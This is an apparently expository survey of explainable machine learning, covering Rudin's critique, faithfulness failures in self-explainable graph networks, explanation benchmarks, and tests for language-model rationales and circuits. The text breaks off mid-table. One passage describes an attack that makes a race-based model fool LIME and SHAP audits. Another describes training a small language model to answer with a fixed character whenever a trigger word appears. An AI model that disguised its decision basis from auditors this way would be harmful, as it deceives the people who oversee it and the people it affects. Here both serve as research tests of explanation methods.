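*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that it may be better not to use complex models in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where errors do serious harm, because explanations of them always leave something out. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected usually cannot tell which group their case belongs to.

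An explanation can match 100% of a model's predictions and still be unfaithful, because it may use different features from the model. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. These models usually depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin examined. A rule based on race could therefore match many of the predictions, even though the model never used race.

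Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The simpler model is also easier to use correctly. If people mistype 1% of the inputs to COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

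A defender of post-hoc methods could reply that an attribution has a narrower purpose than copying the model and can be exact, as TreeSHAP's are for some definitions of a missing feature. Rudin would call the result a summary of the model's predictions instead of an explanation. The dispute is partly about words, but different models, such as "and" and "or", can have identical Shapley values, so someone who needs to know which model made a decision has to see the model itself.

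The claim about accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, like those used to test the Explainable Boosting Machine. For computer vision, Rudin hopes to build some interpretability into neural networks without losing accuracy. Self-explainable graph networks are an attempt to do the same for graphs.

### Networks that select their own explanation

A self-explainable graph network has two parts, both of them usually graph networks. The *extractor* e scores every node or edge and selects a subgraph, and the *classifier* g predicts the label from that subgraph alone:

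f(G) = g(e(G))

The selected subgraph serves as the explanation. This is the graph version of the two-part text models in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. The two parts learn together, and training must keep the subgraph small, or the extractor could select the whole graph. Three designs that recur in the experiments do this differently. SMGNN penalises the average score. GSAT treats each score as the probability of keeping a node or edge, and penalises scores that differ from a preset value. DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph.

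Early tests cast doubt on the idea that these networks are faithful by design. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that their faithfulness varied greatly between data sets, especially when compared with an uninformed baseline. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues identified ways that information from outside the selected subgraph leaks into the prediction. Many extractors give unselected edges low scores instead of zero, so some messages still pass along them. Some classifiers reuse the extractor's internal numbers, which already contain information from the whole graph.

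Stopping the leaks only partly helped. On the data sets where a small explanation made sense, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 comparisons when the last step combined information only from the selected subgraph. Forcing scores to be exactly zero improved another design, RAGE, but cut GSAT's accuracy on one data set from 92% to 53%, because networks are hard to train with exact zeros.

A further problem is that a network fed its own selected subgraph often selected different edges, as Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. Edges in the known correct explanation mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some unimportant edges changed. Lowering the scores of these unstable edges improved the explanations and added only about 4–6% to the computation.

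### How an accurate network can give an unrelated explanation

Even without leaks, the selected subgraph can be unrelated to how the network computes the label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple task. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are not connected to any other node and give no information about the label.

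A network can solve this task perfectly as follows. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. If blue is in the majority, it selects the violet node, and otherwise it selects the green one. The classifier outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green. For a graph with six red and four blue nodes, the explanation is therefore "the green node". The classifier did receive only this node, but the extractor had already computed the answer by counting and used the green node only as a code for the result. Swapping the roles of green and violet would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

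Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that such a network can achieve the best possible value of the training objective, under these conditions:

- The graph fully determines the correct label.
- For each class there is a separate node that occurs in every graph, as the green and violet nodes do.
- The extractor makes all-or-nothing selections and always selects something.

The theorem covers GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs. The penalty for size helps explain the result. With all-or-nothing selections, SMGNN's objective is the prediction error plus λ times the share of nodes selected. In the example with 12 nodes, selecting the green node adds a penalty of λ/12. Selecting four of the red nodes would be more informative, because four reds are enough to stop the four blues from winning, whichever other nodes are missing. But the penalty would be four times as large, and the prediction would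 be no more accurate.

A more general version of the theorem doesn't require the same nodes in every graph. It requires only that each class has its own collection of uninformative subgraphs, that every graph contains one from its class's collection, and that these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation. The theorems show only that such solutions exist and that the objective does not penalise them, so experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches them.

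### Why common tests miss it, and one that catches it

The example with six red and four blue nodes also shows why some tests miss unfaithful explanations. RFid− deletes random edges, but the network only counts colours, so its answer stays the same. Fid− removes everything except the green node. The extractor then counts zero red and zero blue nodes, finds no blue majority and selects green again, so the explanation passes. Feeding the network its own explanation, as Tai and colleagues did, would also miss the problem here. The violet explanations do fail Fid−, because keeping only the violet node also leaves red and blue tied at zero, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

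Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

G′ is any graph that contains the whole explanation R and any part of the rest of G, and d measures how far the output changes. The test result is the largest change found. In the example, keeping the green node but removing three of the six red ones would put blue ahead by four to three and change the output, which proves that the green node was not enough to determine the prediction. Trying every G′ is impractical, so the experiments used 50 for each graph, and an explanation was rejected if any of them changed the prediction or made it very uncertain.

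Someone who controls the training can also make a network produce unrelated explanations on purpose. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues used networks trained this way to check how often different tests reject explanations known to be unfaithful. On the colour task, RFid− rejected at most 11% and a test that swaps in parts of other graphs rejected at most 3%. EST rejected 48–49%, which rose to about 65% when it tried more graphs. On molecules, Fid+ rejected 4–5% and EST rejected 94–97%. But on graphs made from handwritten digits, two of the older tests rejected 99%.

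### What happened in ordinary training

In the more important experiments, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained each design with its normal objective and did not try to produce bad explanations. They did, however, choose settings that favour small explanations. For example, DIR kept 1% of the graph on the colour task instead of their standard 50%. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that each test rejected, leaving out two cases in which DIR did not learn the task well.

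| Task | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue than red? | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Which digit? | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Is the molecule mutagenic? | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
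| Is the text positive? | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The unrelated explanations described by the theory also appeared in practice. DIR and SMGNN selected green and violet nodes on the colour task, and SMGNN selected background pixels on the digits. On the texts, DIR selected punctuation and words such as "the". On molecules, GSAT and SMGNN selected single atoms that have little bearing on the label instead of chemical groups. But GSAT correctly selected the strokes of the digits, and SMGNN selected emotional words in the texts. The same design can therefore give good explanations on one task and meaningless ones on another, with high accuracy on both.

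The older tests' results also varied widely between training runs. Fid− rejected an average of 54.1% of SMGNN's explanations on the colour task, with a standard deviation of 45.1 points between runs. An auditor who tested a single network could easily have accepted nearly all of its explanations.

EST also has weaknesses. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations of the texts because GSAT had selected the entire text every time, leaving nothing to remove. It may also reject a faithful explanation if removing nodes creates a graph so unlike the training data that the network's predictions become unreliable. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. A high rejection rate is therefore a reason to inspect the explanations, as they did, but it doesn't prove them meaningless.

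### When the smallest explanation is not faithful

The two parts of the network use the green and violet nodes as a shared code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that explanations can fail even without such a code. It proves that, if the classifier applies the correct rule to whatever subgraph it receives, several popular designs minimize their objective when they select the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph.

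Suppose the rule is "the graph contains at least one edge" and the graph is a triangle. This is the "or" model with three inputs instead of two. The smallest explanation is any one of the three edges. Removing that edge leaves two others, so the label never changes, and the explanation scores zero for necessity. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. The explanation is therefore completely unfaithful by this definition, although it is perfectly sufficient and so correctly shows what evidence is enough.

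A more serious fault appears with a second rule, "every node has at least one edge". The smallest explanation of the triangle is again a single edge, because a graph made of one edge and its two ends satisfies the rule. But this edge is not sufficient once the third node is present, since that node could be isolated. And because the explanation is the same for both rules, it doesn't show which one the network follows.

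Minimal explanations work when the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present. If a molecule counts as mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group, the smallest explanation is a nitro group, and no other atoms can change the answer. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove this for all rules of this form. Many artificial tests, including several by Ying and colleagues, use planted patterns, so good results on them may not carry over to rules about counts or the whole graph.

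### What this means for Rudin's argument

These results do not refute Rudin. The colour task can be solved with a short scorecard that adds 1 for each blue node, subtracts 1 for each red node, and answers 1 if the total is above zero. The scorecard has no separate part that selects the evidence, so its whole calculation is visible, and anyone can see that green and violet nodes do not affect the answer. In a self-explainable graph network, by contrast, people can read only the subgraph that passes between the two parts, and both parts are as hard to follow as any other neural network.

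The results show that building explanations into a model doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. They also make Rudin's advice harder to follow for data without meaningful columns. A scorecard for molecules could include an item such as "contains a nitro group", which chemists can define and a simple program can check. But if a neural network filled in an item such as "contains a dangerous group", the scorecard would be readable while the reason for that answer would again be hidden.

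Some graph networks have no separate selecting part. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) presents one whose output is exactly the sum of contributions from each node's features, with small losses in accuracy. This rules out the green-node code, but the network still differs from a scorecard, which has fixed weights that anyone can read before a decision. The network calculates each feature's weight anew for every graph, and the contributions do not show how it arrived at those weights.

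Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues combine a simple, readable model for properties such as counts with a self-explainable network for patterns of connections. Training determines how much the prediction relies on each. The combined model performed as well as or better than ordinary self-explainable networks on three artificial and five real data sets. A person can check the readable part line by line, but the part that selects patterns still needs a test such as EST.

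## Benchmark toolkits: scoring explanations and checking the scores

A few lines of code can run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results often conflict. Benchmark toolkits are libraries that help users choose between the methods. The user supplies a trained model, some inputs and each method's explanations. The toolkit scores the explanations on several metrics, averages the scores over the inputs and ranks the methods. Many explanation methods have been published with much less testing. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed new methods. A third of those papers offered only anecdotal evidence that their method worked.

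### Quantus and OpenXAI

Quantus supplies metrics but no data sets. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count 27 metrics in Quantus and sort them into six families. Peter and colleagues counted 36 in their survey of time-series software, probably because the library has grown.

| Family | What it checks | Metrics |
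|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the attributions match the model's behaviour | 9 |
| Localisation | Whether the attributions fall inside a region marked in advance | 6 |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly | 4 |
| Complexity | How many features share the credit | 3 |
| Axiomatic | Whether properties such as completeness hold | 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights do | 2 |

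Only the first family measures faithfulness directly. An explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly robust and quite useless.

*OpenXAI* (2022) presents a more complete package, with data sets, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. Two of its metrics measure the average change in the model's output when the program randomly alters some of the input features. PGI (prediction gap on important features) is the change when it alters the features that an explanation ranks highest. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) is the change when it alters those ranked lowest, so a low PGU is good. Six other metrics compare the explanation with a reference explanation, for example by counting how many of the top features the two share. For logistic regression, the reference is the model's own weights. Neural networks have no such reference, so only PGI and PGU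 can be used for them.

Rawal and colleagues object to using the weights in this way. Suppose a model has two features with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Any explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets full marks. The same explanation would also get full marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter. The reference weights are also the same for every input, whereas single predictions are explained individually because the reasons can differ from case to case.

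### Disagreement among methods and among metrics

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Rawal and colleagues give an example in which a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all count glucose level as evidence for diabetes, but SHAP counts body mass index as evidence against it, while the other two count it as evidence for it. Plain gradients rank a measure of family history first.

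The metrics meant to settle such conflicts also disagree with one another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett and colleagues used ideas from the study of psychological tests to check, among other things, whether a metric ranks heat-map methods consistently from image to image, and whether metrics meant to measure the same property agree. The metrics were unreliable for the image classifier they tested. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several metrics and to look for the causes when the results vary.

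The problem also affects explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to the reasons that language models gave for their answers to common-sense questions. Across four models, the tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

When Rawal and colleagues ran OpenXAI's metrics on four data sets, the six metrics that use a reference disagreed considerably. Barr and colleagues had reported similar disagreement among faithfulness metrics in 2023. A method that assigns attributions at random ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU, which casts doubt on whether they measure faithfulness.

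### Four scores for the same explanations

Pereira and colleagues used Quantus to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 tabular data sets, with logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble. They measured faithfulness with two metrics. Faithfulness Estimate removes features and measures how well the attributions correlate with the changes in the prediction. Selectivity removes features one after another, starting with the most important, like the deletion test for images. Quantus' version of Selectivity takes images as input, so they reshaped each table row to have one feature per pixel. They also measured the average and the largest change in an explanation when the input changed slightly.

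The table shows average scores for the largest group of results. These come from models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, on inputs that all three models classified correctly.

| | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
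| Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

Feature Ablation scores far higher than LIME on the first metric, Faithfulness Estimate, but all three methods score almost equally on the second. Pereira and colleagues suggest that Feature Ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the metric work in similar ways. Both replace features and record the change in the output, so a high score shows little more than agreement between the two calculations.

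Pereira and colleagues conclude that the quality of explanations depends more on the complexity of the data than on the accuracy of the model. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and a fifth metric, Complexity, which measures how widely an explanation spreads credit across the features. But the highest possible value of this metric is the natural logarithm of the number of features. That maximum rises from about 1.4 for their smallest data set, with 4 features, to 7.5 for their largest, with 1,776, so some of the correlation results from the formula itself.

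### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström and colleagues, who also developed Quantus, proposed MetaQuantus, a way to test metrics, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). It perturbs either the inputs or the model's weights and computes the metric again. A reliable metric should give nearly the same scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order after a slight perturbation, but its scores should clearly change after a disruptive one. Neither check requires a correct explanation for comparison.

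*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) reports that this study and three others that tested metrics all concluded that many widely used metrics have limited reliability and behave differently from one experiment to the next.

A metric could pass both of MetaQuantus' checks and still measure the wrong thing. If metrics test different claims about a model, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, even perfectly reliable ones would give conflicting results. Checking validity directly requires cases where the right explanation is known.

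### Hand-built networks

Lee and colleagues modeled XAI-Units, the benchmark that exposed the DeepLIFT discrepancy in Captum, on software unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. For most of its tests on tabular data, they set a network's weights by hand so that it computes a simple rule exactly, then derive the expected attributions from that rule.

In one test, a category c determines how much a number x counts. A model of credit scores might work this way if salary mattered more for older clients. Suppose the network multiplies x by 1 if c is 0 and by 3 if c is 1. For x = 2 and c = 1, its output is 6. The expected attributions come from setting the features to 0 in turn:

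1. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x should get 6.
2. Setting c to 0 as well changes nothing, so c should get 0.

The benchmark then measures the average squared difference between a method's attributions and the expected ones. The table gives these errors for four of the hand-built networks. In the "conflicting features" test, one feature cancels another's effect, just as a fever-reducing drug can make a normal temperature uninformative.

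| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflicting features | "And" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |

Every method in the table gives the right answer for the weighted sum, where each feature acts independently. The interaction test is harder to interpret, because the expected answer depends on the order of the two steps. If c went first, the output would fall from 6 to 2 and then to 0, so c would get 4 and x would get 2. The Shapley values average the two orders, giving 4 to x and 2 to c, so even perfectly computed Shapley values would have a squared error of 4 in this example. In the test of conflicting features, XAI-Units removes the category first. What the network computes is therefore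 known for certain, but the toolkit's "known answers" also depend partly on a convention for dividing the credit.

The tests of "and" and "or" have a similar limit. When both inputs are true, the expected attributions in XAI-Units are the same for both models, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that a method can distinguish them.

Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. On the conflicting features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues think the errors differ because the conflict in the hand-built network pushes a neuron to zero, where its gradient disappears, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over several neurons.

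They also built a test for language models by training a small one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". An explanation of that reply should point to that word. On the more heavily trained of two versions, Feature Ablation scored a perfect 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. On the milder version, no method scored above 0.078. The heavier training also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%.

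### Known data and unknown models

Training an ordinary network on artificial data generated by a known rule would be easier, but faithful explanations might not match that rule, because the network may have learned a different one that fits the data equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A *Rashomon set* is a collection of models that perform about equally well.

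Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained convolutional networks to name the shapes. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, only 50–53% did, although the networks were at least as accurate. Lee and colleagues infer that these networks had learned to use the background. If so, a benchmark that treats only the shape as the correct answer would penalise a faithful heat map.

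Vision transformers are harder to judge. Even with balanced backgrounds, only about 70% of their attribution fell on the shape. The networks may have used the background, or the attribution methods may work less well on transformers, and it is impossible to tell which from the score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore take the correct explanation from the trained model instead of the data. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. They measure a part's importance by how much the model's score falls when they remove the part from the drawing. Some training pictures also lack parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. The reference explanation stays valid even if the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong part.

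They converted the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then to time series by following each outline and recording its distance from the centre. For tables, they used three features, each with 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and defined a feature's importance as the change in the output when its value drops by one step. In the results below, an overlap of 1 is a perfect match. Separation measures how well a method distinguishes important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

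| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, separation | Time series, overlap | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the input | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |

Metrics still ranked the methods differently when the correct explanation was agreed. On the silhouettes, LIME ranks last by overlap and first by separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the picture into regions, which kept credit away from the empty background, but then assigned credit wrongly among the parts of the bird.

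The gradient's near-perfect score on the table is less impressive than it looks. The reference measures the effect of a change of only 0.01, which is almost the same quantity as a gradient. The other methods in that column mostly compare the input with a baseline of zero, which is a different question. The network in this test learned to say whether the following sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

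For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is about 0.77, and x₁ contributes 0.5 of it. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0028, about 45 times as much. If the network has learned this formula, the reference treats x₁ as almost irrelevant, although setting x₁ to zero would reverse the answer.

### AXE: scoring without an answer key

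Rawal and colleagues try to do without known answers. Their method, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output from other cases:

1. For one input, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k records in the data set that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for those records to guess its prediction for the input.
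4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the guess is right.

For the diabetes patient, using the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

AXE follows from three principles that Rawal and colleagues propose for any metric:

- *Local contextualization*: the best explanation should be able to differ from one input to another.
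- *Model relativism*: it should also be able to differ from one model to another.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs.

The first principle rules out using a linear model's weights as the reference for every input. The second rules out judging a heat map by a region that someone marked without regard to the model. PGI and PGU break the third, because they run the model on altered inputs. Rawal and colleagues add that such metrics favour particular methods. LIME, SHAP or the plain gradient scores best depending on how a metric alters the input, much as Yeh and colleagues found for infidelity.

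*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to models that make almost the same predictions. The experiment, which also appeared in the 2025 paper, uses an attack that Slack and colleagues devised. The attacker starts with a model that decides by race or gender and changes its behaviour only on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The model still discriminates against real people, but its explanations now attribute its decisions to a harmless feature, called a foil.

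The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. Some named race or gender as the most important feature, and others named a foil. A good metric should rate the first kind better. In ten tests on data about credit, re-arrest and crime rates, AXE rated the correct explanations better in all ten, PGI in seven and PGU in three. In one test on the re-arrest data, the correct explanations scored 0.968 and the foil 0.761 on AXE, compared with 0.006 and 0.035 on PGI. The attack exploits unrealistic inputs, so it can distort the scores of a metric that also uses them.

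### Predictive features that the model never used

A feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it, as race does in Rudin's example of re-arrest models. AXE could give a high score to an explanation that named race, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model used it. The ten tests did little to probe this weakness because the foils were poor predictors, scoring between 0.68 and 0.77, compared with at least 0.95 for race or gender. A foil that closely tracked race, as a postcode might, would be much harder to reject.

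The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each feature is present half the time. Either feature alone predicts the output no better than chance, so AXE with n = 1 would give a poor score to an explanation that named either one. The problem disappears with n = 2.

Rawal and colleagues defend prediction as a standard by citing user studies, which suggest that useful explanations help people anticipate what a model will do. That is a good reason to value such explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed that an explanation can help users without being faithful. AXE would also favour a program that tried different sets of features for each input and kept whichever gave the right guess. The program would need only a table of the model's past predictions and could score very well without examining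 how the model works.

The most serious problem is that AXE cannot always distinguish between models in the Rashomon sets that the 2026 paper discusses. Suppose two features are equal in every record, and two models make identical predictions on the data, one using only the first feature and the other using only the second. AXE uses only the records, the predictions and the explanation, so it must give any explanation the same score for both models. It therefore cannot meet the aim of model relativism when models agree on every record but use different features. Rawal and colleagues make the narrower claim that AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set that make different predictions.

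Running both models on an input where the two features differ would distinguish the models. But the data contains no such input, so the third principle rules out this test. Choosing between AXE and a metric that alters the inputs therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between conditional and interventional Shapley values.

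## Language models: testing accounts of internal computation and written reasons

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. People explain its outputs in several ways. An attribution scores the words in the prompt. A circuit is a diagram of the parts of the network that produce a certain behaviour. The model can also write out its reasons, which tree ensembles and image classifiers can't do. Finding a circuit requires the model's weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can collect written reasons.

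### Deleting words from a sentence

DeYoung and colleagues compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency by deleting words and running the model again. If the rationale for the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is "gorgeous" and "seductive", the sufficiency test runs the model on "gorgeous seductive", which hardly anyone would write. The broken grammar alone can lower the model's confidence, as grey holes did in the photographs. Deleting random words usually lowers confidence too, so a high comprehensiveness score is little evidence by itself that the rationale is faithful.

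Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each rationale with 50 random sets of words of the same size. Broken grammar affects the random sets as well, so the rationale has to do better than they do. The score is

retention = [s(rationale kept) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In their example, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty one. With only the two words of the rationale, it gives 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If this retention is higher than that of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

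Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the test, but replace the other words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. They leave out replacements that give away the label. The review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the retention falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%. ICE therefore shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of edit. It doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because the new text has the right length but is no more natural.

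The experiments tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. Attributions came from attention weights and from gradients, and the rationale was always the top 20% of tokens. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model | Task | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
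| Llama 3.2 | Is a long film review positive? | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral | What is a news story about? | 51.7% | 42.7% |

An auditor would rate Llama 3.2's attention weights highly on the first task after testing them only by deleting words, but worse than random after testing them only by replacing words. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 model-task pairs across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. On long reviews, deletion usually gave the lower win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long text does more damage than replacing it.

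With deletion, 18 of 56 attributions did worse than random words. Nine of those had win rates between 45% and 50%, so they may be no worse than random. But in four examples with Llama 3.1, gradients gave the most weight to words such as "a" instead of the adjectives, and lost to every random set.

The wording of the prompt also affects the win rate. On short film reviews, attention weights in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. Win rates were unrelated to how well the attributions matched words that people had marked as evidence, which further supports treating faithfulness and plausibility separately.

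The win rate only uses scores with the rationale kept, so it tests sufficiency and not comprehensiveness.

### Toolkits for looking inside a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside a language model to find out what it does with the words in its input, which word attributions don't show. Their toolkits need the model's weights and its *activations*, the numbers that each part of the network outputs for a given input.

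TransformerLens, a widely used library, loads open-weight models and lets a programmer read or overwrite their activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) released AutoCircuit with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. It works with TransformerLens models and speeds up experiments that overwrite many activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit that finds circuits and then runs six kinds of check on them, including whether the same method finds a similar circuit from a different sample of the data.

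A second group of libraries trains *sparse autoencoders*. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable concept. Attribution-graph tools, such as the open-source circuit-tracer, then show how these features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. These tools usually first replace part of the network with a sparse approximation, so their graphs are only as faithful as that approximation.

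### Activation patching

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The most studied example comes from Wang and colleagues (2023), who looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary".

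Researchers find such circuits by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose this difference is 4.
2. Run the model on a similar sentence with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and store all the activations.
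3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored value from the second. Every later component recalculates with the changed value.
4. Record the new difference. If it falls to 1, the head was carrying information about the names that the model needed. If it stays at 4, either the head is irrelevant or another head does the same job, as in the "or" model.
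5. Repeat for the other components.

The same procedure works for single connections, by changing only what one component receives from another. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports that even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 connections between its 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, input and output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch, which avoids running the model once per connection. A variant, EAP-IG, improves the estimates by averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.

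### The faithfulness score for circuits

To test a finished circuit, researchers keep its activations and replace everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average score, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.3 and the fully replaced model 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8.

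A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a higher value is not better. A circuit that leaves out some heads that favour "John" might score 4.7 on the task, for a faithfulness of 1.2, which would make it better at the task than the model it is meant to describe. A second measure, completeness, is calculated by replacing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, and its ideal value is 0. Faithfulness and completeness correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales.

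Researchers often settle for a cut-off. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four open models handle the difference between living and non-living things, and takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

The score depends heavily on what replaces the rest of the network. Suppose a model's score is a × b, and the proposed circuit contains component a but not b. On the sentence being tested, a and b both output 3, so the full model scores 9. Across many sentences, a averages 0 and b averages 2. On another sentence, chosen to supply replacement values, a is −3 and b is 1.

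| Replacement | Circuit score | Score with everything replaced | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
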